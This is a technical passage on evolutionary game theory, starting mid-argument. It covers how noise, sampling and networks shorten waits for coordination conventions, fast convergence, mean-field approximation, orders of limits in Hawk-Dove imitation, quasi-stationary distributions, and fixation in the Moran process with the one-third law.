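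The population now reaches A in the medium run by following the mean dynamic, without any rare event. The starting state doesn't matter because only one basin of attraction is left. The very-long-run theory still predicts the right convention, but its prediction rests on a comparison of improbable escapes, which play no part in what happens.

### Why the same error rate can mean 13 periods or 10¹⁸

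Agents with uniform mistakes and logit agents may both play A 5 percent of the time when everyone else plays B. Yet a population of a hundred agents with uniform mistakes takes about 10¹⁹ periods to switch to A, while a hundred logit agents take about a dozen. The times differ because logit agents choose A more often as it spreads. Once 12 percent of the population plays A, they choose it 13 percent of the time, whereas agents with uniform mistakes stay at 5 percent until the tipping point. To estimate a waiting time, one needs to know how the error rate changes as an alternative becomes more popular, which a single average rate doesn't show.

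The noise can also come from differences in taste rather than mistakes. Kreindler and Young point out that if people have fixed personal tastes for A or B on top of the payoffs from coordination, and these tastes follow a suitable distribution, a large population behaves as if its members made logit choices. Some people then adopt A early because they like it, which makes A worthwhile for others. In the two laboratory experiments on coordination described above, between 4 and 11 percent of choices were not best replies. Error rates near the threshold for the A/B game are therefore plausible, though these figures are averages over whole sessions, not error rates after a population has settled on the inferior convention.

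The drawback of more noise is that it leaves the population more mixed. At an initial error rate of 12 percent, A attracts a majority even if its advantage is tiny, but the majority may be small. The population settles at about 79 percent A when the advantage is 10 percent, and at about 63 percent when it is 1 percent. At an initial error rate of 5 percent, the A/B population settles above 99 percent A, because a logit agent at A loses twice as much from a mistake as one at B.

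What agents know about the population matters as well. Kreindler and Young consider agents who reply to a random sample of k others instead of the true shares. If α is greater than k − 2, a single A-player in the sample makes A the better reply, and the wait stays bounded at any positive noise level. In the A/B game this covers samples of two. Take the agents from the first table, with uniform mistakes of 5 percent and everyone revising at once, and let each of them look at two others instead of the whole population. An agent then sees at least one A-player with probability 2x − x², so the expected share of A in the next period is

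0.05 + 0.9 × (2x − x²).

When agents see only small samples, the share of a large population playing A rises from zero to about 5, 14, 28, 48 and 71 percent over the first five periods, and ends up near 95 percent. With full information, a hundred agents with the same payoffs and mistake rate took 7.9 × 10¹⁸ periods to move to A. When few agents play A, a small sample usually contains none of them, but occasionally it overstates their share enough to make A look like the better reply. These errors start the spread of A, and full information removes them.

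Networks can speed up the process in other ways, because a small group of neighbours may settle on A by themselves. One can sometimes bound the wait even without knowing who is connected to whom. *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2012) gives an example with the payoffs of the A/B game, in which a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider once a week and initially err one time in ten, they will widely adopt the new technology in less than seven months on any network where everyone has at least one neighbour. *The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) derives another bound that holds for any network.

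### What "fast convergence" means

Kreindler and Young call selection fast if the expected wait until a majority plays A has an upper limit that does not depend on population size. This definition says nothing about how long the majority lasts. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, therefore add a second requirement. A model has *fast convergence* to a set of states if it does both of the following:

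- It reaches the set *quickly*. The expected wait, from whichever starting state is worst, stays bounded as the population grows. Time runs so that each agent revises about once per unit.
- It leaves the set *slowly*. For any fixed length of time, the probability that the population moves clearly outside the set within that time goes to zero as the population grows.

The second condition deliberately uses a probability rather than the expected time until the population leaves. A small chance of getting trapped in the set for a very long time can make the expected time huge, even if the population usually leaves at once.

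"Quickly" means that the wait stays below a fixed limit as the population grows, even if that limit is large. A model with a limit of a million revisions per agent converges quickly in this sense. Ten A/B agents with uniform mistakes reach A within a thousand periods, but the family of models they belong to does not have fast convergence. Predicting a particular population therefore still requires calculating the wait for its actual size.

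To prove fast convergence, Ellison and colleagues use a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number V that measures how far the population is from the target set. If V is never negative and falls on average by at least c per unit of time whenever the population is outside the target set, the expected time to reach the set is at most V(start)/c. This is like dividing a distance by a minimum speed, except that the minimum only has to hold on average, so the process may sometimes move backwards.

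In the A/B game with logit choice, V can be the share of the population not playing A, which starts at 1. At an initial error rate of 5 percent, f(x) − x is at least 0.0118 while half the population or less plays A. The expected wait for a majority to play A is therefore at most 1/0.0118, or about 85 revisions per agent. This bound is much longer than the mean dynamic's large-population approximation of 13 revisions per agent, but it holds for every population size.

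A similar condition ensures that the population leaves the target set slowly. If V still falls on average just outside the set, and a single revision can move the population only a little, then getting far from the set takes many steps against the drift. The probability of getting that far before returning to the set shrinks exponentially with the number of agents.

The criterion also shows why convergence isn't fast when agents reply to the whole population with uniform mistakes. If 20 percent of them play A, a revising agent picks A only 5 percent of the time, so the expected share of A-players falls. The population is therefore slow to leave the set of states where fewer than 20 percent play A. A pattern that is easy to reach and hard to leave, but that the population eventually leaves, is called a *metastable regime*. A large population at B is a typical example.

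Ellison and colleagues also apply their method to cases where one differential equation for the shares of A and B isn't enough. In one, agents meet at random and learn only from their own recent opponents, with more weight on the latest matches. Agents revise one at a time and choose at random with probability ε. In the A/B game, it is enough for each remembered match to count two thirds as much as the one after it. The latest opponent then has more than a third of the total weight, so an agent who has just met an A-player finds A the better reply regardless of earlier matches. An agent whose latest opponent played B may also choose A if the two opponents before that played A, so A's share is expected to grow. At any positive noise level, this model has fast convergence to states where more than 1 − 1.2ε of the agents play A.

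With more than two strategies, noise helps less reliably. Under logit choice with very high noise, agents pick among m strategies almost at random, so only about 1/m of the population plays the best one. With very low noise, the population remains stuck at an inferior convention. Ellison and colleagues find that intermediate noise levels quickly produce a majority for the best convention, but only if its payoff advantage is large enough. With three conventions, a payoff at least 2.64 times that of the second-best is sufficient. If the payoffs of all the conventions are close enough together, no noise level works. The result that 12 percent is always enough therefore applies only to games with two strategies.

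### Muddling through

Binmore and Samuelson shorten the wait by adding noise to the learning process. Their agents, called muddlers, learn by trial and imitation rather than by calculating a best reply. From time to time, an agent compares its recent average payoff, plus a random shock, with a fixed aspiration level. If the total falls short, the agent abandons its strategy and copies a randomly chosen member of the population. With a small probability λ, the mutation rate, it instead adopts the strategy that member is not playing.

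Bad luck can make an agent abandon a good strategy, so imitation often moves the population in the wrong direction. A mutation is needed only to introduce a strategy that nobody plays, which may then spread through muddling alone. In a population of fixed size, the wait is therefore roughly proportional to 1/λ when mutations are very rare. In the model of Mailath and colleagues, where an escape needs z mutations at once, the wait is roughly proportional to 1/λᶻ.

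For 100 agents who need 33 mutations to escape, halving the mutation rate about doubles the wait for muddlers but multiplies the wait for agents who choose best replies by 2³³, which is more than eight billion. At a mutation rate of one in a thousand, Binmore and Samuelson put the expected waits at about 3 × 10⁵ for muddlers and 1.7 × 10⁷² for the best-reply agents.

The muddlers' wait is still not bounded as the population grows, as one of Binmore and Samuelson's own examples illustrates. It has two strategies, X and Y, and describes each by the chance that an agent who reconsiders will abandon it:

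| | Opponents play X | Opponents play Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays X | 0 | 0.75 |
| Agent plays Y | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each strategy does better against itself, and the tipping point is at exactly one half. Suppose everyone plays Y and one mutant introduces X. Until X reaches half the population, X-players are more likely to abandon their strategy than Y-players, so X has to spread against the average direction of change. Its chance of success falls exponentially with the number of agents, and the wait to leave Y grows by a factor of about 1.125 per agent. This compounds to a factor of about 130,000 for 100 agents, which is tolerable in a simulation, and about 10⁵¹ for 1,000 agents. Learning noise of this kind makes the long-run prediction relevant for larger populations than rare mutations alone would, but unlike enough logit noise, it doesn't remove the trap.

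Muddling can also change which equilibrium the long-run theory selects. Neither strategy in the example is risk-dominant, and counting mistakes gives a tie. But with N agents, the stationary distribution puts about (4/3)ᴺ times as much weight on X as on Y, or 3 × 10¹² times as much for a hundred agents. When nearly everyone plays X, the X-players are rarely disappointed and so almost never switch, while the few Y-players give up their strategy a quarter of the time. When nearly everyone plays Y, even the Y-players often give up their strategy. X is the equilibrium with the higher payoff, and Binmore and Samuelson show that it is still selected if the payoffs change slightly so that Y becomes risk-dominant.

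In their general formula, the comparison depends on the logarithms of the two abandonment probabilities, averaged over all possible shares of X and Y. Strategy X wins if

∫₀¹ ln(chance of abandoning Y) dk > ∫₀¹ ln(chance of abandoning X) dk,

where k is the share of the population that plays X. The logarithm gives great weight to states in which agents almost never abandon a strategy, and this favours the equilibrium where everyone is satisfied.

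If one equilibrium has both the higher payoff and risk dominance, as A does in the A/B game, muddling selects it too. The disagreement concerns games like the Stag Hunt, where it depends on why people change strategy. If they mostly do so for reasons unrelated to the game, the chances of abandoning the two strategies become nearly equal everywhere. The more satisfying equilibrium then loses its extra stability, and the model usually selects the risk-dominant strategy. The same happens when muddling is very close to best reply. Binmore and Samuelson conclude that risk dominance is the better guide to unimportant games, whose payoffs have little influence on what people do.

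The payoff-dominant equilibrium has its best chance when the risk-dominant strategy earns more against the other strategy than against itself. Binmore and Samuelson mention experiments by Paul Straub in which the risk-dominant equilibrium was the most common outcome in seven of eight games. The eighth was the only game that met this condition. This result fits their model but is weak evidence for its long-run predictions, because the equilibrium people reach in a short experiment may depend mainly on how they start.

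## Deterministic approximation and the order of limits

Over a short experiment or a typical simulation, the outcome depends on where the population starts. The mean dynamic, a differential equation that describes the expected motion of the strategy shares and ignores chance, predicts the outcome from a given starting point. How much chance matters depends on the size of the population and how long one observes it.

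### From single revisions to a differential equation

Suppose that a share x of N agents plays A. One random agent reconsiders every 1/N units of time, so each agent reconsiders once per unit on average. Let p(x) be the probability that an agent who reconsiders picks A. The share rises by 1/N if a B-player reconsiders and picks A, which has probability (1 − x)p(x). It falls by 1/N if an A-player reconsiders and picks B, which has probability x(1 − p(x)). The expected change in one revision is therefore

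(1/N) × [(1 − x)p(x) − x(1 − p(x))] = (1/N) × [p(x) − x].

With N revisions per unit of time, the mean dynamic is

dx/dt = p(x) − x.

For logit choice, this is the equation that Kreindler and Young use. For agents who choose best replies but make mistakes 5 percent of the time, the A/B game gives

dx/dt = 0.05 − x if x < 1/3, and dx/dt = 0.95 − x if x > 1/3.

In each basin of attraction, the distance to the rest point shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. A population that starts with 30 percent at A has 14 percent there after one revision per agent and 6 percent after three. If it starts with 40 percent at A, the corresponding shares are 75 and 92 percent.

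In a finite population, the share of agents playing A fluctuates around this path. Once the population has settled near 95 percent A, each agent independently plays A with probability 0.95. The standard deviation of the share is then √(0.95 × 0.05 / N), which is 2.2 percentage points for 100 agents and 0.22 points for 10,000.

### How closely a finite population follows the path

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, put a bound on the chance of a large error. Fix a horizon T, and let D be the largest gap between the actual shares and the solution of the mean dynamic at any time up to T. If the population is large enough, then for any gap δ,

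P(D ≥ δ) ≤ 2m × exp(−δ²cN).

Here m is the number of shares that can vary independently, which is one in a two-strategy game. The constant c depends on the game, the revision rule and the horizon, but not on the population size or the starting state. For a fixed horizon, the chance of an error larger than δ thus falls exponentially as the population grows.

The proof relies on two facts. First, each revision moves the shares by only 1/N, and the random parts of many revisions largely cancel. Second, the mean dynamic can magnify an early error only at a limited rate, because its slope changes gradually from one state to the next.

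Because errors can be magnified over time, the bound is very weak for long horizons. In Benaïm and Weibull's formula, c is proportional to exp(−2λT)/T, where λ limits how fast two neighbouring solutions can move apart. In the A/B game with logit choice and η = 0.25, λ is 2, so extending the horizon by one revision per agent multiplies the population needed for a given guarantee by more than 54. This is far too cautious for planning a simulation, because the formula applies the worst magnification throughout, even though errors shrink near a stable rest point.

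The typical error falls only as 1/√N, which is consistent with the exponential bound. A gap of two percentage points is an ordinary fluctuation with 100 agents, but it is about nine standard deviations with 10,000.

Recent work finds the same square-root rate in richer models. Pedroso, Agazzi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Analysis of Continuous-time Finite-state Mean Field Games with Discounted Payoffs*, justify the approximation for games in which each agent also has its own state, which changes with its actions. Grassi (2026), in *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games*, proves a similar result. In one application, people pay for a shared resource with tokens, and each person's state is their token balance. Grassi's simulations confirm an error of order 1/√N. For games between several groups of players, *Homogenization and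 Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) also derives a square-root dependence on the group sizes when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

Benaïm and Weibull's theorem requires choice probabilities that change smoothly with the population state. Logit choice meets this condition, but best response with uniform mistakes violates it, though only at the tipping point, where p(x) jumps from 0.05 to 0.95. Roth and Sandholm later extended the theory to such rules by allowing a range of slopes at the jump. A population that starts exactly at one third can then follow several solutions, one towards A, one towards B and one that stays put. Under the extended theorem, a large population probably remains close to one of them.

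*From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2023) uses this extension for populations that mix conformists with people who prefer the rarer option. Small populations of this kind can fluctuate forever. In simulations with 30 to 3,840 agents and 100 runs per size, the highest and lowest shares moved closer together as the population grew and eventually merged. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that the fluctuations vanish in the large-population limit. *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) obtains the same result for agents who copy the highest earners, and *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (2026) extends it to populations that combine imitators with both kinds of best-responders. A persistent oscillation in a simulation with 40 such agents may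 therefore result from the small population size.

### How long the approximation lasts

Benaïm and Weibull also show that a large population takes a very long time to leave an attractor, a state or set of states towards which the mean dynamic pulls the population from all sides. They choose a region around the attractor that the mean dynamic never leaves, and from whose edge it moves inward by some margin within one unit of time. To escape, the population has to deviate from the mean dynamic by more than that margin during at least one unit. The chance of this in any single unit is exponentially small, and adding up the units gives

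P(exit by time t) ≤ 2m(t + 1) × exp(−γN),

where γ is a positive constant. The expected time until the population leaves is at least exp(γN)/(4m) − 1. The long waits to leave B in the A/B game with logit choice and η = 0.25 follow this pattern.

The approximation is less informative about a population that starts at a rest point. Sandholm (1999), in *Evolution and Equilibrium under Inexact Information*, points out that a large enough population starting at a rest point, even an unstable one, stays close to it over any fixed horizon, because the expected motion is almost zero. The A/B game with η = 0.25 has an unstable rest point at 23.5 percent A. Chance soon pushes the population away from it, and the mean dynamic then carries the population further. Making the population a hundred times larger delays its departure by only about two revisions per agent.

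Sandholm distinguishes the two kinds of rest point by multiplying the deviations by √N. At this scale, the motion of a large population is close to a *diffusion*, a continuous random process with a drift. The drift pulls the population back towards a stable rest point, so the probability distribution of the deviations settles into a fixed form, whereas deviations from an unstable rest point keep growing.

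These results do not establish where the population spends most of its time in the very long run. Over any fixed horizon, a large enough population follows the mean dynamic throughout. But a population of any fixed size whose members keep making mistakes eventually leaves the attractor where it started. Under the mean dynamic, a population at B with 5 percent mistakes stays at 5 percent A forever. An actual population of 100 eventually leaves B and then spends almost all its time at A.

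Benaïm and Weibull prove that, over an unlimited run, a large population spends almost all of its time near states that the mean dynamic revisits, which in two-strategy games are its rest points. To find which of these states it spends most of its time near, one also needs the probabilities of rare escapes, which depend on details that the mean dynamic leaves out. Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, compares two imitation rules with the same mean dynamic. Under the first, an agent's chance of switching depends only on its own payoff, and under the second, only on the payoff of the agent it observes. In some coordination games, the first rule leads to the payoff-dominant equilibrium in the very long run, while the second leads to the safe one.

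### Which quantity goes to its limit first

Time, population size and noise can each go to an extreme, and the order can change the prediction. While one quantity goes to its limit, the others stay fixed, so the first limit sets the terms for the rest. For an A/B population that starts at B and makes mistakes at rate ε/2, the main possibilities are:

| First limit | Second limit | What the result describes | Prediction |
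|---|---|---|---|
| Population grows | Time grows | The mean dynamic and the rest point it leads to | Share at A stays near ε/2 |
| Noise vanishes | Time grows | Agents who never make mistakes | Everyone stays at B |
| Time grows | Population grows | The stationary distribution of a very large population with ordinary noise | Share at A is near 1 − ε/2 |
| Time grows | Noise vanishes | The stochastically stable states of a population of given size | Everyone plays A |

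The main disagreement here is between predictions that take the time limit first and those that take it later. When the time limit comes first, the order of the population and noise limits makes no important difference, since both orders lead to everyone playing A as ε becomes small. This agreement does not extend to every game and revision rule. Binmore and Samuelson found that it can fail when agents imitate.

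### Hawk–Dove under imitation

In the Hawk–Dove game introduced earlier, two Doves get 2 each, two Hawks get 0 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 3 and the Dove gets 1. If a share h of the population plays Hawk, Hawks earn 3(1 − h) on average and Doves earn 2 − h. These average payoffs are equal when half the population plays Hawk.

Instead of comparing single matches, as in the earlier version, the agents now follow a rule that Benaïm and Weibull discuss. An agent who reconsiders draws an aspiration level at random between 0 and 4. If its average payoff is lower, it copies a randomly chosen other agent. A Hawk is therefore dissatisfied with probability (1 + 3h)/4 and a Dove with probability (2 + h)/4. The mean dynamic in a large population is

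dh/dt = h(1 − h) × [(2 + h)/4 − (1 + 3h)/4] = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h)/4.

This is the *replicator equation*, the standard model of natural selection in an infinite population, with time running at a quarter of the usual speed. It has rest points at no Hawks, half Hawks and all Hawks, but only the one at half Hawks is stable.

Now let an agent who reconsiders ignore this rule with a small probability ε, the mutation rate, and simply switch to the other strategy. For small ε, the formula for the stationary distribution gives the following shares of time in which both strategies are present:

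| Agents | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0.6% | 0.006% | less than 0.001% |
| 100 | 98% | 32% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 200 | more than 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% | 16% |

The population grows down each column while the mutation rate stays fixed, and the mixture becomes dominant. Mutations become rarer along each row while the population size stays fixed, and states in which everyone plays the same strategy become dominant. Both trends continue beyond the table, so taking the two limits in different orders gives opposite predictions.

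This is because mutations and population size affect different waiting times. A population of Hawks can change only through a mutation, which takes 1/ε revisions on average. The lone Dove earns 1 while the Hawks earn almost nothing, so imitation favours it, but its strategy still dies out by chance about three times in four. The population therefore remains at Hawk for about 4/ε revisions, whatever its size. The mixture lasts until chance eliminates one of the strategies, even though the mean dynamic pushes the population back towards the mixture. This takes about 1.9 million revisions for 100 agents, and for large populations the time grows by a factor of about 1.08 with each additional agent. Rare mutations hardly affect this time.

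At ε = 10⁻⁴, 100 agents spend about 40,000 revisions at Hawk for every 1.9 million in the mixture. At ε = 10⁻⁸, they spend 400 million at Hawk.

Sandholm's general result for imitation in two-strategy games uses a function J. In this example,

J(x) = ∫₀ˣ ln[(2 + h)/(1 + 3h)] dh,

where the fraction compares a Dove's chance of being dissatisfied with a Hawk's. J is 0 when everyone plays Dove, 0.141 at the even mixture and 0.061 when everyone plays Hawk. If the population grows first, the state with the highest J gets all the weight, and this is the mixture. If noise vanishes first, only the two uniform states remain in the comparison, and all-Hawk has the higher J. With 100 agents, it gets about 370 times as much weight as all-Dove, although everyone earns nothing there.

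If mutations become rarer as the population grows, the outcome depends on the relative speeds of the two changes. In this example, the outcome is the mixture if ε falls more slowly than exp(−0.08N) and all-Hawk if ε falls faster.

Binmore and Samuelson prefer to let the population grow first in economic applications, because people experiment and make mistakes fairly often. Sandholm adds that genetic mutations may be rare enough to justify the opposite order in biology. In a model with given numbers, one can compare the two waiting times directly instead of relying on either general argument.

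Sandholm also shows that a small change to the model removes the disagreement. Suppose the population includes at least one committed agent who always plays Hawk and one who always plays Dove. Other agents can then always copy either strategy, so the population can leave a nearly uniform state without a mutation. Both orders of limits now predict the even mixture, and so does the model without mutations, provided the population is large. Sandholm proves this agreement for two strategies and conjectures that it holds for three or more. The difficult case with three or more is when noise vanishes first and the committed agents become a negligible share of the population.

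### Noisy best response and the agreement of both orders

Agents who choose best replies don't need anyone to copy. In a population of Hawks, the first agent to reconsider will usually choose Dove, even if no one else plays it. Noise is then no longer the only way out of a uniform state, and the conflict between the two orders disappears. Sandholm's 2010 paper on orders of limits proves this for a broad class of rules, under these assumptions:

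- The game has two strategies, and its payoffs approach a bounded limit function without too many jumps as the population grows.
- Agents revise one at a time, and the chance of switching depends only on the noise level η and the payoff difference between the strategies.
- As η goes to zero, the chance of switching to a worse strategy falls exponentially, at a rate given by the cost function, and it falls at least as fast for large losses as for small ones.
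- The chance of switching to a better strategy does not fall exponentially.

Under these conditions, the stationary weight of a state in which a share x plays the second strategy is roughly

μ(x) ≈ exp{(N/η) × [I(x) − max I]}.

The function I adds up the costs of mistakes from 0 to x, with a positive sign where the second strategy earns more and a negative sign where it earns less. Only the states where I is highest can be stochastically stable.

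N and 1/η appear in this formula only as a product, so a larger population and lower noise strengthen the same prediction. In the A/B game with uniform mistakes, for example, all-A has about (2/ε)^(N/3) times as much weight as all-B, and this ratio grows when N rises or ε falls. Under imitation in Hawk–Dove, the weight of the mixture relative to all-Hawk is instead roughly proportional to ε × exp(0.08N), so it increases with population size but decreases as mutations become rarer.

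Sandholm proves that the formula holds in the limit whether noise vanishes first, the population grows first, or both change together at any relative speeds. Best response with mistakes, logit choice and probit choice all satisfy the assumptions. Imitation with mutation violates the last one, because an agent in a population of Hawks switches to Dove only with probability ε, even though Dove earns more.

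The theorem's proof uses the product formula for a population that moves up or down one state at a time. That formula is generally unavailable with more than two strategies, and Sandholm leaves that case open. The theorem also compares only exponential rates, so it doesn't determine which state is selected if two have the same maximal I. Because it starts from the stationary distribution, time goes to infinity first in every case it covers. A modeller can therefore ignore the order of the other two limits but still has to check the waiting time.

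### Populations that have settled but not yet been absorbed

If ε is exactly zero in the Hawk–Dove example, imitation eventually eliminates one strategy for good, so every stationary distribution puts all its weight on the all-Hawk and all-Dove states. These distributions are little help in predicting a simulation of 100 agents with 1,000 revisions each, which shows a fluctuating mixture in nearly every run.

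A *quasi-stationary distribution* describes that mixture. Denisov, Vershinina and colleagues (2020), in *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems*, trace the idea to Yaglom, who asked in 1947 how a process is distributed after a long time if it has not yet reached an *absorbing state*, one it can never leave. This distribution can be calculated from the table of transition probabilities with the absorbing states removed. The largest eigenvalue of the remaining table, λ, is the probability that the process avoids absorption for one more revision once its distribution has settled, so the pattern then lasts 1/(1 − λ) revisions on average. The corresponding eigenvector, scaled so that its entries add up to one, is the quasi-stationary distribution. *Quasi-stationary distributions for randomly perturbed dynamical systems* (2011) gives conditions under which this distribution is unique and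 relates it to the attractors of the mean dynamic when chance effects are small.

With 100 agents in the Hawk–Dove example, the mixture averages about 50 Hawks, with a standard deviation of about 12, and lasts about 19,000 revisions per agent. With 200 agents, it lasts about 38 million revisions per agent. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* derives the same exponential growth in duration for a standard model of natural selection when the mean dynamic predicts coexistence. *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2010) explains that if a population in such a game settles into coexistence before either strategy disappears, its state soon stops depending on where it started. One strategy takes over only after this long period of coexistence.

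The method also works for populations without absorbing states. For the A/B population that starts at B, one can treat the states beyond the tipping point as absorbing. The quasi-stationary distribution then has a mean of about five A-players and a standard deviation of 2.2, which matches a simulation of the first million revisions. DeVille and Galiardi (2015), in *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation*, use such a distribution to estimate how long a population remains near one of two stable states. They warn that the usual diffusion approximation gives a slightly wrong switching time in theory, although they could not see the difference in the cases they could simulate.

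A quasi-stationary distribution can also be lower at a rest point than around it. Denisov and colleagues study two populations, males and females, with directly opposed interests. The mean dynamic has a rest point where each population is evenly divided, and the quasi-stationary average lies exactly there. But with 100 or 200 agents in each, the populations circle the rest point and are more often on a ring around it than at the point itself.

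Finite and infinite models can also appear to disagree because authors define metastability differently. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, show that some stable mixtures of the replicator equation do not correspond to metastable states in a large finite population. Their criterion requires both strategies to have a real chance of eventually taking over from the mixture, however long the mixture lasts. With weak selection and an ordinary two-player Hawk–Dove game, this criterion is met only if the equilibrium is at one half. The Hawk–Dove example above has its equilibrium at one half, but its selection is stronger and it fails the criterion, because more than 99 percent of mixtures of 100 agents end with everyone playing Hawk. In a simulation, the mixture would still last for thousands of revisions per agent. For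 weak selection, *Fixation in large populations* (2014) reports that coexistence lasts exponentially long in large populations, but that both strategies have a significant chance of taking over only if the equilibrium is close to one half.

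## Imitation with rare mutations in finite populations

A uniform population of imitators can change only through mutation. Its long-run behaviour therefore depends on how often mutants appear and how often a single mutant's strategy spreads to everyone, which biologists call *fixation*. The standard model for calculating how often fixation happens is the Moran process, which evolutionary game theorists took from population genetics.

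### The Moran process

Suppose that i of N agents play A and the rest play B. One step of the process goes as follows:

1. Every agent plays every other agent and earns an average payoff, π.
2. The payoff determines the agent's fitness, 1 − w + wπ. The *selection intensity* w lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the game matters compared with a background fitness of 1.
3. One agent reproduces. An agent with twice the fitness is twice as likely to be the one.
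4. The offspring inherits its parent's strategy and replaces a random member of the population.

In a model of culture, the last two parts describe a random agent who copies somebody else's strategy, usually that of a successful agent.

Let f be the fitness of an A-player and g that of a B-player. The number of A-players rises by one if an A-player reproduces and a B-player dies, and it falls by one in the opposite case:

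chance of a step up = [i f / (i f + (N − i) g)] × (N − i)/N

chance of a step down = [(N − i) g / (i f + (N − i) g)] × i/N

Dividing the second by the first leaves only γᵢ = g/f, the ratio of the two fitnesses when there are i A-players.

Let φᵢ be the probability that A eventually takes over from i players. It must equal the average of its values after the next step, which means that

φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ = γᵢ × (φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁).

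Each additional A-player thus raises the chance of a takeover by γᵢ times as much as the one before. The first A-player raises it from 0 to φ₁, and all N increases together must add up to 1. The fixation probability of a single A-player is therefore

ρ_A = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_N₋₁).

Traulsen and Hauert (2009) derive the formula this way in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* for any process in which the count changes by at most one per step. If the strategies always have equal fitness, every γ is 1 and the probability is 1/N, the neutral benchmark.

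Take four agents who play the A/B game with w = ½:

| A-players | Fitness of A | Fitness of B | γ | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 7/6 | 1/2 | 3/7 | 4/7 |

The sum is 1 + 5/3 + 4/3 + 4/7 = 32/7, so a single A-player takes over with probability 7/32, or about 22 percent. Multiplying this by the last product, 4/7, gives the fixation probability of a single B-player among three A-players, 1/8. Both are below the neutral 25 percent because a player whose strategy no one else uses does badly in a coordination game. This early disadvantage matters far more in a larger population, and with 100 agents and the same w, a single A-player's chance is roughly one in a million.

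### Evolutionary stability and the one-third law

In an infinite population, B is *evolutionarily stable* if a very small group of A-players does worse than the B-players around it. Both conventions in the A/B game meet this condition. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, argue that it isn't enough when the population is finite, because chance can carry a mutant through the states where it is at a disadvantage. They call B evolutionarily stable in a population of N if selection opposes both of the following:

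- Invasion: a single A-player has lower fitness than the B-players.
- Replacement: a single A-player's fixation probability is below 1/N.

With a, b, c and d as the payoffs of A against A, A against B, B against A and B against B, selection opposes replacement under weak selection if

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

In a large population this becomes a + 2b < c + 2d. For two competing conventions, this means that the tipping point, the share of the population that must play A before A becomes the better strategy, is above one third. If the tipping point is below one third, selection favours A replacing B, a result known as the *one-third law*.

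The fraction one third comes from the formula for ρ_A. When selection is weak, γᵢ is approximately 1 + w(π_B − π_A), and it appears in N − i of the products. The payoff difference therefore counts N − 1 times when there is one A-player and once when there are N − 1. With these weights, the average share of A-players is one third. Because the payoff difference is linear in that share, its weighted average equals its value when one third of the population plays A.

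The A/B game lies exactly on the boundary, so the first-order effect of selection cancels out. If two A-players get 3 each instead of 2, the tipping point falls to one quarter. B is still evolutionarily stable in an infinite population, but in a population of four with w = 0.1, a single A-player has a 25.7 percent chance of taking over. It earns nothing at first, while the B-players average 2/3, but A's gains after it has spread a little are slightly larger than this early disadvantage.

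Nowak and colleagues apply the law to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, competes with a strategy that always defects. In a large population, selection favours tit-for-tat replacing defection if the average game lasts more than 3 rounds. The average must exceed 6.75 rounds with four agents and 10.5 with three, because helping a competitor is a serious disadvantage in such small groups.

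The law assumes a well-mixed population, payoffs that are linear in the strategy shares, a large N and very weak selection. It also assumes that no second mutation occurs before the first mutant's descendants take over or die out. Even when these assumptions hold, "selection favours replacement" may not mean much, because a mutant with a 1.1/N chance of taking over a population of 1,000 still succeeds only about once in 900 attempts.

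### Population size times selection intensity

The one-third law is supposed to hold for large populations, but Nowak and colleagues themselves point out that, for any fixed selection intensity w above zero, the fixation probability in a coordination game goes to zero as the population size N grows. In *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof (2006) resolve this apparent contradiction by showing that the two results describe different limits of the same process, and that which limit applies depends on the product Nw.

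If selection is weak and the population large, a mutant's fixation probability relative to the neutral benchmark is 1/S, where

S = ∫₀¹ exp[−Nw ∫₀ʸ (π_A − π_B) dx] dy.

In the modified A/B game, where two A-players get 3 each, π_A − π_B is 4x − 1. This gives:

| Nw | Fixation probability of A, relative to neutral |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.01 |
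| 100 | 0.00003 |

Selection favours A when Nw is below about 6.5 and opposes it above that. In the one-third law, w shrinks so fast as N grows that Nw stays close to zero. In the traditional theory, w stays fixed as N grows, so Nw becomes very large and it becomes practically impossible for A to overcome its disadvantage below the tipping point.

Traulsen and colleagues find the same two limits in a model where agents compare payoffs in pairs and in the Wright–Fisher process, which replaces a whole generation at once. Between the limits there is no universal fraction like one third, because the threshold depends on all four payoffs. The traditional concept often applies to simulations, since even a thousand agents with w = 0.1 have an Nw of 100. Traulsen and colleagues observed in 2006 that nobody had yet shown a traditionally stable strategy being replaced in a simulation, because selection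 in simulations is usually strong.

In *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, Molina and Earn (2021) prove that for any finite population size, however large, there are cases where selection opposes the invasion of mutants with arbitrarily small effects but favours their fixation. They also identify conditions under which this can't happen, including some for the snowdrift game, a common model of cooperation.

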